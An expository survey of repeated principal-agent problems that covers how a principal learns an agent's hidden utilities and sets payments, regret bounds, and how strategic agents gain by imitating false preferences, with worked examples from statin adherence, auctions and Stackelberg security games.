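# Incentive compatibility when a principal learns an agent's preferences and sets its payments

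## The problem of paying an agent whose preferences are unknown

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the choices of another, the agent, who has interests of its own. For example, an employer depends on a worker, an insurer on its customers, and a landlord on a tenant. The principal usually responds by paying more for the choices it prefers. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the problem to conflicting aims and information that only the agent has. If the agent had no private information, they point out, the principal could write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, however much their aims differed.

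The principal and the agent often deal with each other many times. The principal may know little about the agent's preferences at the start, but it can watch what the agent chooses under one set of payments and use that to set the next. An agent who knows this has a reason to choose differently, because its choices affect its later payments.

### One round

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives a simple form of the model. The agent has $n$ actions, and each action $a$ is worth $s_a$ to it before any payment. These values form the agent's utility vector, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, which the principal never sees. In each round, the principal first announces a payment $\pi_a$ for every action, and the agent then takes the action with the largest $s_a + \pi_a$. The principal sees which action the agent took, pays the amount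 announced for it and receives a benefit of its own, worth $\theta_a$ on average.

The agent's choices depend only on the differences between the entries of $s$. Adding 5 to every entry would change no choice, so the principal could not detect it by observing the agent, and Dogan and colleagues therefore fix one entry at zero. To obtain action $j$, a principal who knew $s$ would only need to pay slightly more than $\max_a s_a - s_j$, the gap between the agent's favourite action and $j$, and nothing for any other action. It would choose the $j$ that left it the most after payment.

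Dogan and colleagues apply the model to people taking statins, a long-term treatment that many abandon. They cite World Health Organization figures that patients fail to take their medication as prescribed about half the time. The principal is a health provider, which offers weekly payments for four levels of adherence, from almost none to at least 80 per cent. The provider can use pill counts or electronic devices to measure how much medicine the patient took, but it cannot observe how the patient weighs the health benefit against side effects, effort and expense.

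In a smaller example with invented numbers, a patient can take the medicine on no days, four days or seven days a week. For one kind of patient, the trouble and discomfort of each day's medicine is as bad as losing 1 dollar, and for the other kind it is as bad as losing 2 dollars. The provider knows that both kinds exist but not which kind it faces.

| Days of treatment | Worth to the provider | Utility, low-cost patient | Utility, high-cost patient |
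|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | −4 | −8 |
| 7 | 17 | −7 | −14 |

If the provider knew the patient had the low cost, it would pay 7 dollars for seven days and keep 10. It would buy only four days from a high-cost patient, paying 8 dollars and keeping 4, because the three extra days would bring in 5 dollars and cost 6.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

Economists call the provider's problem private information, or adverse selection. The agent knows something about itself that the principal doesn't, and that affects the agent's choice. Laffont and Martimort use the term "adverse selection" because it is customary, though they think "hidden knowledge" probably describes the situation better.

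Moral hazard, or hidden action, is a different problem, in which the principal may know what the agent wants but cannot see what the agent does. The provider would face moral hazard if it had no pill counts and could measure only the patient's cholesterol, which depends on the medicine, diet and luck. It would then have to pay for results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which moderate effort brings the principal a reward of 1 or 7 with equal probability, while greater effort brings 1 with probability 1/6 and 7 with probability 5/6. A principal who receives 1 can suspect moderate effort but cannot be sure. Dütting and colleagues draw the same distinction between contract design, which is about getting agents to exert effort, and mechanism design, which is about getting them to report truthfully.

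Laffont and Martimort show that a hidden action costs the principal nothing extra if the agent is indifferent to risk and can bear losses, since the principal can reward good results and fine bad ones enough to make effort worthwhile for the agent on average. Under the same conditions, hidden knowledge that the agent already has when offered the contract generally still costs the principal something.

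### Incentive compatibility and information rent

Suppose the provider asks patients for their daily cost. Those who answer "1 dollar" get 7 dollars for seven days of treatment, and those who answer "2 dollars" get 8 dollars for four days. This is a direct mechanism, which asks the agent for its private information and then applies a fixed rule. A low-cost patient who answers truthfully breaks even. The same patient gains 4 dollars by answering "2 dollars", because four days of treatment cost 4 dollars and pay 8.

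A mechanism is incentive compatible when truthful behaviour is a best response for the agent, which is not the case here. The provider can fix this by raising the payment for seven days to 11 dollars. The low-cost patient then gains 4 dollars from either four days or seven, and an extra cent makes seven the better choice. A high-cost patient would lose about 3 dollars by taking seven days, and so still chooses four.

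The repair leaves the low-cost patient with 4 dollars more than the provider would have paid if it knew the patient's cost. This surplus is an information rent, the amount the agent gains because the principal does not know its utility. In the basic model of Laffont and Martimort, the rent equals the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity the principal wants from the high-cost agent, here 1 × 4. The provider could avoid the rent by offering 7 dollars for seven days and nothing for four. High-cost patients would then drop out, and with these numbers the saving makes up for losing them only if more than half of all patients have the low cost.

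The provider could do all this without talking to patients, by posting the two options as a menu (a fixed list of action-and-payment pairs) and letting patients pick. Laffont and Martimort stress that incentive compatibility is mainly a constraint on what agents choose and doesn't require the two sides to communicate.

### Many rounds

Suppose the same provider and patient meet every week. A myopic agent maximises only its payoff in the current round, so it behaves truthfully every time, in the sense that it chooses the action that is best under its true utility plus the payments on offer. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) studies a principal who faces a myopic agent with fixed, hidden preferences.

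A patient agent also considers how its choice today will affect its later payoffs. The usual model uses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to this one. The round after next has weight $\gamma^2$, and so on. Over infinitely many rounds, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted horizon, which is 10 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 rounds for $\gamma = 0.99$. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, note that the discount factor can represent a bias towards the present or the agent's doubt that it will still be participating later.

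Such an agent's behavior depends on how it expects the principal to use the evidence. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a particular use. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that, before the first round, the principal fixes a policy that determines the next offer for every possible history, and that the agent knows this policy. The principal may still use everything it learns, but only as the policy specifies. Laffont and Martimort describe a principal without commitment, who learns the agent's type from the option the agent selects, then goes back on the contract and proposes a new one that takes away the agent's entire rent. An agent who expects this has less reason to select that option.

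Researchers measure the principal's performance by its regret, the total shortfall from some benchmark over $T$ rounds. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, regret depends on the choice of benchmark. Suppose the low-cost patient acts every week like a high-cost one, and the provider settles on paying 8 dollars for four days, which leaves it with 4 dollars a week. No other fixed offer would have earned more against the behaviour the provider has seen, so its regret by the ordinary measure is zero. But a truthful patient would have accepted 7 dollars for seven days, leaving the provider with 10 dollars a week.

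Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, make the same argument about a buyer who accepts only very low prices until the seller learns to offer nothing else. They add that policy regret, a stronger measure built for opponents who adapt, also fails to capture this loss. They instead use strategic regret, which Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) defined in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* as the principal's loss compared with the best fixed offer made to a truthful agent. For a seller who meets a buyer with value $v$ in $T$ rounds, strategic regret is $Tv$ minus the revenue the seller collects. For the provider, it is 6 dollars a week.

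### Choices as reports

The low-cost patient in that example never says anything false. The provider treats each choice as evidence about the patient's utility vector, so when the patient refuses the better-paid seven days, the provider infers that the extra days are costly. Choices therefore serve as reports, and an agent can misreport its preferences through them. A single false choice, the consistent imitation of another utility vector, and a false statement are easy to confuse.

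An agent makes a false choice when its action in a round does not maximize its true utility plus the payments on offer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina say that a buyer "lies" whenever she rejects a price below her value. A single lie can mislead the seller in every later round. For example, suppose a seller knows that a buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and searches for it by repeated halving, starting with a price of 1/2. If the buyer's value is 1 but she refuses, the seller concludes that her value is below 1/2, and every later price is below 1/2 too. The refusal costs her the 1/2 she would have gained in the first round.

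Imitation is more thorough than an isolated false choice. The agent picks a false utility vector to represent its pretended preferences and makes every choice as an agent with that vector would. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a poacher who reacts to patrols as if black-market prices were different, so that the agency running the patrols learns the wrong payoffs. An isolated false choice may conflict with later honest ones, which can alert the principal. But perfect imitation leaves exactly the record that an agent who truly had the pretended preferences would have left, so no statistical test on that record alone can tell the two agents apart.

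An agent can make a false statement only where the mechanism asks it a question. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who may sell a piano to Peter. Each names a valuation, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the price halfway between. Suppose the piano is worth 400 dollars to her and 600 to him. Honest answers give a price of 500, but if Erika says 500, the price rises to 550. Peter is likewise tempted to understate his valuation. Misstating a valuation does not in itself reduce either one's payoff, so the only restraint is the risk of losing the sale. An agent that misleads the principal by choosing a worse action, however, gives up whatever the better action would have brought in that round. Reddi and Brunskill cite the temptation to misstate preferences as a reason a principal cannot simply ask for them. An agent may also be able to mislead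 in both ways. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), a forward-looking agent first reports a type and then chooses an action, considering later rounds in both decisions.

### Why learning gives the agent a reason to mislead

The weekly provider could post the same menu forever, with $8 for four days and $11.01 for seven, whatever the patient does. The low-cost patient would then have no reason to hide their cost and would take the medicine every day. But the provider would keep paying the $4 rent each week because it would not use what it had learned about the patient's cost.

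Suppose instead that, as soon as the patient's choice reveals the low cost, the provider cuts the payment for seven days to 7 dollars and stops paying for four. An honest choice in the first week then earns the patient 4 dollars once and nothing afterwards. Choosing four days earns one cent less in the first week but preserves a gain of 4 dollars in every later week. The data are useful to the principal only if they change later payments, and that change gives the agent a reason to distort the data. Haghtalab and colleagues write that long-lived agents "will generally not volunteer information that can be used against them".

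How much can a principal learn from an agent's honest choices, and how much does the agent gain by faking them? Does the revelation principle, the theorem that lets a designer search only among incentive-compatible direct mechanisms, help a principal who has to learn as it goes? The answers may depend on how slowly the principal reacts, whether it can learn from other agents, and whether preferences change over time. Some principals also cannot commit to a payment rule, cannot see the agent's actions, or cannot compute or afford the mechanism that would be best in theory.

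## How a principal learns preferences from honest choices

Suppose for now that the agent behaves truthfully in every round, as a myopic agent would. If it takes action $i$ when the payments are $\pi$, the principal can conclude that

$$s_i + \pi_i \ge s_a + \pi_a \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

A round with $n$ actions therefore yields $n-1$ inequalities. Rearranging one gives $s_a - s_i \le \pi_i - \pi_a$, which limits how much more the agent can value an action $a$ it turned down than the action $i$ it took.

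### Narrowing down the utility vector

The low-cost patient from the earlier example has a utility of 0 for no treatment, −4 for four days a week and −7 for seven. This time the provider does not know that there are only two kinds of patient, so it starts with no idea of $s_4$ and $s_7$, the patient's utilities for four and seven days. It makes three offers, in dollars.

| Payment for 4 days | Payment for 7 days | Patient's choice | What the provider can conclude |
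|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 days | $s_4 \ge -6$ and $s_4 - s_7 \ge 2$ |
| 5 | 10 | 7 days | $s_7 \ge -10$ and $s_4 - s_7 \le 5$ |
| 3 | 5 | none | $s_4 \le -3$ and $s_7 \le -5$ |

The first choice alone rules out the high-cost patient, whose utility for four days is −8. After three weeks, the provider knows that four days cost the patient between 3 and 6 dollars and the three extra days cost between 2 and 5 dollars.

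On a graph with $s_4$ on one axis and $s_7$ on the other, the remaining possibilities form a polygon. Each new choice either cuts a piece off the polygon along straight lines or leaves it unchanged. Repeating an old offer never cuts anything off, because a truthful patient would make the same choice again. To keep learning, the provider must make offers whose outcome it cannot predict, and some of these will cost it more than the offer it currently thinks best.

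Every inequality compares two entries of $s$, so even unlimited offers would reveal only the differences between utilities. These differences are enough to set payments, because the smallest payment that secures an action is a difference between utilities. But the principal cannot learn how well off the agent is overall. It can learn whether the agent would rather walk away only if walking away is one of the actions, as "no treatment" is here.

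### Random offers with a safety margin

Dogan and colleagues turn these inequalities into a method for setting payments. The principal begins by offering the largest permitted payment for each action in turn, which gives it one observation of its own benefit from each. From then on, it explores in round $t$ with probability $m/t$, where $m$ is a number it fixes in advance, and it always explores while $t$ is no larger than $m$. To explore, it draws a payment for every action at random from the permitted range. In the remaining rounds it uses what it has learned:

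1. It finds a utility vector $\hat{s}$ that satisfies all the inequalities so far. This is a linear feasibility problem, the search for any point that meets a list of linear constraints, and standard software can solve it.
2. For each action $j$, it calculates the smallest payment it believes sufficient, $\max_a \hat{s}_a - \hat{s}_j$, and adds a safety margin of $2\beta_t$.
3. It subtracts this payment from its average benefit from $j$ so far, picks the action with the most left over, and offers the payment for that action alone.

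The principal adds the margin because offering too little can lose it far more than offering too much. If it offers a cent too much, it loses only that cent, but if it offers a cent too little, the agent takes its own favourite action and the principal loses everything it hoped to gain from $j$. $\beta_t$ is meant to cover the error in any one entry of $\hat{s}$, and the principal doubles it because the payment depends on two entries.

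How large $\beta_t$ must be depends on how quickly random offers eliminate wrong vectors. Dogan and colleagues prove that if a vector is wrong by more than $\beta$ in some entry, one exploratory round rules it out with probability at least $\alpha\beta^2$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Small errors are hard to detect because agents with such similar preferences would make the same choice under most offers. After $\eta$ exploratory rounds, a given vector with an error above $\beta$ remains with probability at most about $(1-\alpha\beta^2)^\eta$. Dogan and colleagues therefore set $\beta_t$ to about $\sqrt{\log \eta/(\alpha\eta)}$, so quadrupling the number of exploratory rounds roughly halves the margin.

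Dogan and colleagues measure regret against a principal who knows the agent's utility vector and its own average benefits from the start, and they state a bound of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$. The proof has a gap. When they add up the safety margins, they treat the number of exploratory rounds as if it rose by one in every round, but under the schedule $m/t$ it grows only like $m \log t$. With $m = 19$, for example, lengthening the game from 2,100 rounds to a million would shrink the margin by only about a quarter, while the stated rate would require a fall of more than 90 per cent. The principal pays the margin in nearly every round, so the argument does not establish the bound for this schedule.

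### Forty years of simulated statin treatment

Dogan and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients who take statins from age 40 to 80, a total of 2,100 weeks. They based the provider's costs on a large study of patient healthcare spending. They drew each patient's perceived benefit from a distribution fitted to long-run adherence data, and combined it with a burden that rises with the square of adherence. With these figures, a patient with the average perceived benefit would choose the second-lowest of the four adherence levels if unpaid, and would need to be paid about $1.70 a week to move to the highest.

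The provider's regret was about 71 per cent lower with 19 weeks of pure exploration at the start than with 13. Extending the period to 26 weeks made the outcome somewhat worse, because the provider kept paying for experiments it no longer needed. The estimates moved towards the patients' true utilities, and in most weeks the patients chose the level the provider was aiming for.

These results come from ten repetitions of the whole sequence with ten simulated patients, all programmed to choose truthfully. They show that the estimator can work at a realistic scale when its assumptions hold, but not how real patients would respond to payments that depend on their past choices.

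### Searching one action at a time

The method also scales badly with the number of actions. An exploratory offer can tell two utility vectors apart only if the agent would choose differently under each. Dogan and colleagues guarantee that such offers occur by considering draws in which two particular actions receive high payments and the other $n-2$ all receive low ones. Under their assumptions, each payment is low enough with probability below one half, so the chance that all $n-2$ are low enough falls exponentially with $n$. With twelve actions, it is below one in a thousand. The constant $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion, which raises the regret bound because the bound contains $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

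*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by not using random payments. In its Incentivized Principal-Agent Algorithm (IPA), the principal offers a payment for only one action at a time. The agent takes either that action or its favourite among the rest, so each response shows whether the payment was high enough. The principal can find the smallest sufficient payment by binary search, halving the range of possible values in every round.

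The experiment has five actions, which give the agent utilities of 0.64, 0.99, 0.73, 0.61 and 0.59. Without payment, the agent takes action 2. To get the agent to take action 3, the principal must pay 0.99 − 0.73 = 0.26, but at the start it knows only that the required payment is between 0 and 1.

| Round | Payment offered for action 3 | Agent's total from action 3 | Agent takes | Remaining range |
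|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.23 | action 3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 | action 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.105 | action 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1.0425 | action 3 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | 1.0113 | action 3 | 0.25 to 0.2813 |
| 6 | 0.2656 | 0.9956 | action 3 | 0.25 to 0.2656 |

After $k$ rounds, the range has width $1/2^k$. The principal, who must know $T$ in advance, searches for $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ rounds per action, which narrows the range to at most $1/T$. It then sets the payment to the upper end of the range plus $1/T$, so that the agent strictly prefers the action. This payment exceeds the minimum by at most $2/T$, so the total overpayment over all $T$ rounds is at most 2.

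Once the principal has worked out the payments, it still has to learn which action is best for itself. This is an ordinary bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The reward from each action is the principal's benefit minus the payment for that action. Scheid and colleagues let the principal use any standard bandit algorithm, such as UCB, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. In the five-action example, the principal's average benefits are 0.30, 0.24, 0.88, 0.07 and 0.65. Action 3 leaves it with 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62 a round, while the next best, action 5, leaves 0.25.

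The principal avoids the exponential dependence by testing each action separately and paying nothing for the others, so it never has to wait for a lucky combination of payments. The searches take about $n \log_2 T$ rounds in total, which is 70 for five actions and 10,000 rounds. The regret of IPA is the sum of the regret from these searches, the small overpayment, and the regret of the bandit algorithm. With UCB, the total is at most of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$, and only of order $\log T$ when the best action is clearly better than the others. This leaves little room for improvement, because even a principal who knew $s$ would have to learn its own benefits and would face the usual lower bounds on regret in bandit problems.

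In Scheid and colleagues' experiment, averaged over 100 runs, IPA had almost the same regret as a version of UCB that knew the agent's utilities from the start. The method of Dogan and colleagues did worse. When its exploration setting $m$ was below 500, regret grew in proportion to $T$ on some runs, and when $m$ was above 500, the principal wasted rounds on exploration. A principal facing an unfamiliar agent would have no obvious way to choose $m$, and IPA has no such setting.

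### When the available actions change

Binary search becomes harder if the agent faces a different set of actions in each round. Scheid and colleagues extend IPA to actions described by $d$ features, where the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the features and the principal has to learn the weights. In a search round, the principal offers payments for two actions that are large enough to make the agent prefer them to all others, and learns from which of the two the agent takes. The number of search rounds is at most $192\,d\log(dT)$, and regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$ with a suitable bandit algorithm. They did not test this version, because its geometric calculations are tedious to implement.

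How well the principal learns depends heavily on whether it can pay for any action it likes. *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that can only offer the agent a share of the reward. If costs and rewards are the same in every round, the principal can keep its regret down to order $\log\log T$, which hardly grows. But if they vary with the circumstances of each round, regret can grow at least as fast as $T^{1/4}$, even with three actions and two features. This is because some actions may never be the agent's best choice, whatever share it is offered. The principal cannot induce those actions, so it learns little about them until circumstances change and it has to make a guess that adds to its regret.

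### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for both methods assume that all the choices come from one fixed utility vector. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ whatever algorithm the principal uses. This can happen with only three actions and two types of agent, if the principal knows neither type's preferences.

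In their example, the three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Agents of one type take the first action if it pays at least $\Delta$, an unknown number between 0.70 and 0.71, and otherwise take the third. Agents of the other type take the second action without any payment, but switch to the first if it pays more than $\Delta$. The principal does best by offering exactly $\Delta$. If it offers even slightly more, the second type switches too, and the principal keeps about 0.3 from those agents instead of 0.5. With a single fixed agent, a slight overpayment costs the principal only a little, and both methods rely on this.

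The assumption also fails if the agent is still learning its own utility or occasionally makes a false choice. In the method of Dogan and colleagues, contradictory choices can leave no vector that satisfies all the inequalities, in which case the principal at least knows that something is wrong. The binary search in IPA gives no such warning, because a range of possible payments remains after either response to an offer. One false refusal can cause a permanent error, as with the seller who searched by halving.

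The fixed vector need not be the agent's true one, as Dogan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent in the five-action example always behaves as if action 3 were worth 0.43 to it instead of its true value of 0.73. The search then settles on a payment of about 0.56. The principal keeps buying action 3 because it still leaves the principal with 0.32, more than any other action. The regret bound for IPA still holds, but it does not count the 0.30 that the principal overpays in every round, as with the patient who imitated a high-cost one.

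## What an agent gains by acting on pretended preferences

If an agent consistently imitates a false utility vector $s'$, the principal pays it as if $s'$ were true. The agent's problem is to find the $s'$ that maximizes its utility under its true vector $s$.

### Choosing a vector to imitate

A principal who believes in $s'$ expects to pay $\max_a s'_a - s'_j$ for action $j$. It therefore buys the action with the largest

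$$\theta_j - \left(\max_a s'_a - s'_j\right),$$

and the agent who takes this action ends up with

$$s_j + \max_a s'_a - s'_j.$$

The agent wants the payment to be as high as possible, but if it is too high, the principal will switch to another action.

Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the agent pretends to value action 3 at 9.5.

| Action | Agent's true utility | Principal's benefit | Pretended utility | Payment the principal thinks it needs | What the principal would keep |
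|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9.5 | −8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 | 0 | 2 |

An honest agent takes action 2 without payment, because both sides like it best. The agent gets 4 and the principal gets 8. If the agent pretends to have different preferences, the principal believes it must pay 5.5 to get action 2. Paying this leaves the principal with 2.5, which is better than the 2 it would get by letting the agent take action 3 without payment. So the principal pays, and the agent gets 4 + 5.5 = 9.5.

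Once the principal has settled on this payment, the agent loses nothing by keeping up the pretence, because it would also choose action 2 under its true vector when offered 5.5 for it. It loses only in the earlier rounds, when it has to turn down offers it would like to accept.

In the second example, the agent and the principal prefer different actions. Four actions are worth 0, 4, 3 and 6 to the agent and 1, 8, 7 and 2 to the principal. An honest agent prefers action 4, so the principal pays it 2.1 to take action 2 instead, which gives the agent 6.1 and the principal 5.9. If the agent acts as if action 4 were worth 7.8 to it rather than 6, the principal has to pay 3.9 for action 2. The agent then gets 7.9 and the principal 4.1.

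Dogan and colleagues also write the agent's problem as an optimisation programme, but it contains a slip. It requires the principal to prefer the action it pays for to getting any other action for free, as if the agent would take those actions without payment. Their second example fails this condition, since action 3 would be worth 7 to the principal if it cost nothing. The formula above includes the payment the principal would have to make for each action, and both examples satisfy it.

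### The largest possible gain

The principal can always stop paying. The agent would then take its pretended favourite, which is worth at least $\min_a \theta_a$ to the principal, so no pretence can push a well-informed buyer of actions below that amount. Together, the two sides can get at most $\max_a (s_a + \theta_a)$ in a round, because a payment only moves money from one to the other. The agent can therefore get at most

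$$\max_a (s_a + \theta_a) - \min_a \theta_a,$$

which is the figure that Scheid and colleagues give. In the three-action example, this is 12 − 1 = 11, and the principal is left with 1.

The agent can reach this maximum by imitating the vector $s' = -\theta$, as if everything the principal gained were an equal loss to itself. In the example, $-\theta$ is (−1, −8, −2). The agent pretends to prefer action 1, so the principal has to pay 7 for action 2 or 1 for action 3. All three actions would leave the principal with exactly 1. The agent breaks the tie by asking for slightly less than 7 for action 2, and ends up with almost 4 + 7 = 11. The same method works for any $s$ and $\theta$. In the four-action example it also gives the agent 11, compared with 7.9 from exaggerating its liking for action 4.

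A sensible agent would leave the principal a wider margin in favor of action 2. The principal sees only noisy benefits, and the number of rounds it needs to tell two actions apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. If action 2 looks only a cent better than action 1, the principal will often choose action 1 by mistake, and the agent will have to take that action and get nothing from it.

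What the principal already knows may also limit the agent's choice of pretence. Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent's utilities lie in a known interval, and their estimator uses only vectors that fit it. The pretence that earns 11 needs an interval at least 7 wide, while the one in their paper, which earns 9.5, needs an interval at least 9.5 wide. If the interval is only 5 wide, no payment needs to exceed 5, and the agent can get at most 9.

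A principal that knows the possible kinds of agent limits the pretence more tightly. The low-cost patient could gain 4 dollars a week by imitating a high-cost one, the only other kind the provider thought possible. If the provider didn't know the possible kinds, the patient could act as if seven days of treatment cost almost 17 dollars and four days at least 12. The provider would then pay almost 17 dollars for seven days, and the patient would gain almost 10, the entire surplus.

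### Games in which a leader commits first

The same problem arises in any Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. A principal who announces payments is a leader, and the agent is the follower. In general, a leader can influence the follower through its own actions without paying anything, and it may commit to choosing those actions at random with known probabilities.

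*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-by-two example. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 1, 0 | 0, $\alpha$ |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, 1 | 0, $\alpha$ |

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the leader plays top with probability $x$. The follower gets $1 - x$ from left and 0.1 from right, so it plays left as long as $x$ is at most 0.9. Assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does best by choosing $x = 0.9$, which gives the leader 0.9 and the follower 0.1.

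Suppose the follower acts as if right were worth 0.99 to it. It then plays left only if $x$ is at most 0.01, so the leader chooses 0.01. The follower plays left and gets 0.99, while the leader gets 0.01. Birmpas and colleagues let the follower pretend that right is worth exactly 1, which can bring it a payoff of 1. But the leader then gets 0 whatever it does, so the follower gets 1 only if the leader happens to pick $x = 0$. The gain relative to the honest payoff grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks.

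What the follower can achieve depends on the leader's maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee itself when the follower responds in the way worst for it. If $u^L(y, \ell)$ is the leader's payoff when it plays $y$ and the follower responds with $\ell$, this value is

$$M = \max_y \min_\ell u^L(y, \ell).$$

Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower who can fake any responses can get the leader to settle on strategy $x$, with response $j$, exactly when $u^L(x, j) \ge M$.

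This condition is sufficient because the follower can respond to $x$ with $j$ and to every other strategy with whatever is worst for the leader. Every other strategy then gives the leader at most $M$, so none is better for the leader than $x$. The condition is also necessary. If $x$ gave the leader less than $M$, the leader could switch to its maximin strategy and get at least $M$ however the follower responded.

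The same argument applies to payments. A principal can guarantee $\min_a \theta_a$ by offering nothing, and no offer guarantees more, since the agent might still take the worst action. The agent can therefore obtain any payment for action $a$ up to $\theta_a - \min_b \theta_b$. If the agent chooses the action that maximizes the sum of this largest payment and its own utility $s_a$, it gets the maximum found above.

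### Responses that fit some set of preferences

The faked responses in this proof could reveal that the follower is pretending. With real preferences, if a response is best against two of the leader's strategies, it is also best against every mixture of the two. The follower in the proof may play $j$ only against $x$ and something else against every nearby strategy. A leader who tried a few of those strategies might notice that no fixed preferences could explain the responses.

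Birmpas and colleagues therefore ask what the follower can achieve if its responses must fit some payoff matrix, a table of pretended payoffs for every combination of actions. The follower loses nothing under this restriction, because it can still bring about every outcome that gives the leader at least $M$.

The construction resembles the imitation of $-\theta$. For every response $\ell$ other than $j$, the follower's pretended payoff is $-u^L(y, \ell)$, so among these responses it always prefers the one worst for the leader. Let $k$ be the one it prefers when the leader plays $x$. The pretended payoff from $j$ is then

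$$-u^L(y, k) + c\,\left(u^L(x, j) - u^L(y, j)\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive number. At $x$, the second term is zero and $j$ ties with $k$, so $j$ is a best response. If the leader tries to get more out of $j$ than it gets at $x$, the second term becomes negative and the follower abandons $j$.

This is enough if the leader could not guarantee itself more than $u^L(x, j)$ even in a game without $j$. Otherwise, the follower has to rule out some of the other responses by pretending that they give it very low payoffs, and choose $c$ carefully. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a suitable choice always exists and that the follower can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the game.

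The follower can also easily find the best outcome to aim for. For each response $j$, it solves a linear programme to find the strategy $x$ that maximises its true payoff $u^F(x, j)$ subject to $u^L(x, j) \ge M$, and then it takes the best result. In the two-by-two example, $M$ is 0, so the constraint rules nothing out. The best strategy for left is $x = 0$, which gives the follower 1, while right gives it at most $\alpha$.

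Ties are still a problem because the leader may have several equally good strategies and pick one that the follower does not want. If the leader has a single best action against each response, the follower can avoid this by giving up an arbitrarily small part of its gain, as it did above by pretending that right was worth 0.99. This may not work when the leader has several best actions against some response. Birmpas and colleagues describe a game in which the follower could get 1 if the leader broke ties in its favor, but can guarantee itself only 0.

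### When the leader ends up with its maximin value

In some games, the follower does best by pushing the leader all the way down to $M$. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies security games, in which a defender spreads its guards over several targets and an attacker then chooses one target to attack. In the paper's example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, and the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1.

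Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Attacking either target then gives the attacker 0.75 on average. The attacker chooses A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 to it, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A but gets 1.5 on average, and the defender loses 0.5.

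Guarding both targets equally is the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, the attacker has an optimal pretence that leads the defender to play a maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal pretence has this effect. One optimal pretence is that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender could have worked out its maximin strategy from its own payoffs, without watching the attacker.

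These results count only what happens after the defender has finished learning. They also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence even when attacking another target would benefit it more, since a sudden change would alert the defender. With payments, the agent has no reason to drop the pretence, because the action it is paid to take is also the best one under its true preferences.

A follower with few ways to pretend can still harm the leader a lot. In their earlier work on the poacher, Gan and colleagues allow only two sets of black-market prices, so the poacher can imitate only one other kind of poacher. Doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the defender's from 0.5 to 0.

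The same work includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower's pretence helps both sides. Each player does best by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An honest follower defects whatever the leader does, so the leader defects too and each gets −2. If the follower instead acts as if it prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a leader who cooperates, a leader who has to commit to a single action cooperates, and each gets −1. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) describes another harmless case, in which the follower's manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates and so reduces the leader's regret.

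When the principal sets payments, an agent rarely does best by acting on its true preferences. As long as the principal keeps more than its maximin value, the agent can gain by asking for a little more money.

### Hiding what the agent can do

An agent can also misrepresent its abilities. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, mention a software developer who hides an efficient way of working while the client is planning a project. In their model, the principal pays for results and has inferred from experience what results the agent can produce and at what cost. It assumes that it knows all the agent's options and chooses the contract that would earn it the most if it were right. Deng and Li treat this as the end point of repeated dealings, when the principal's beliefs have stopped changing.

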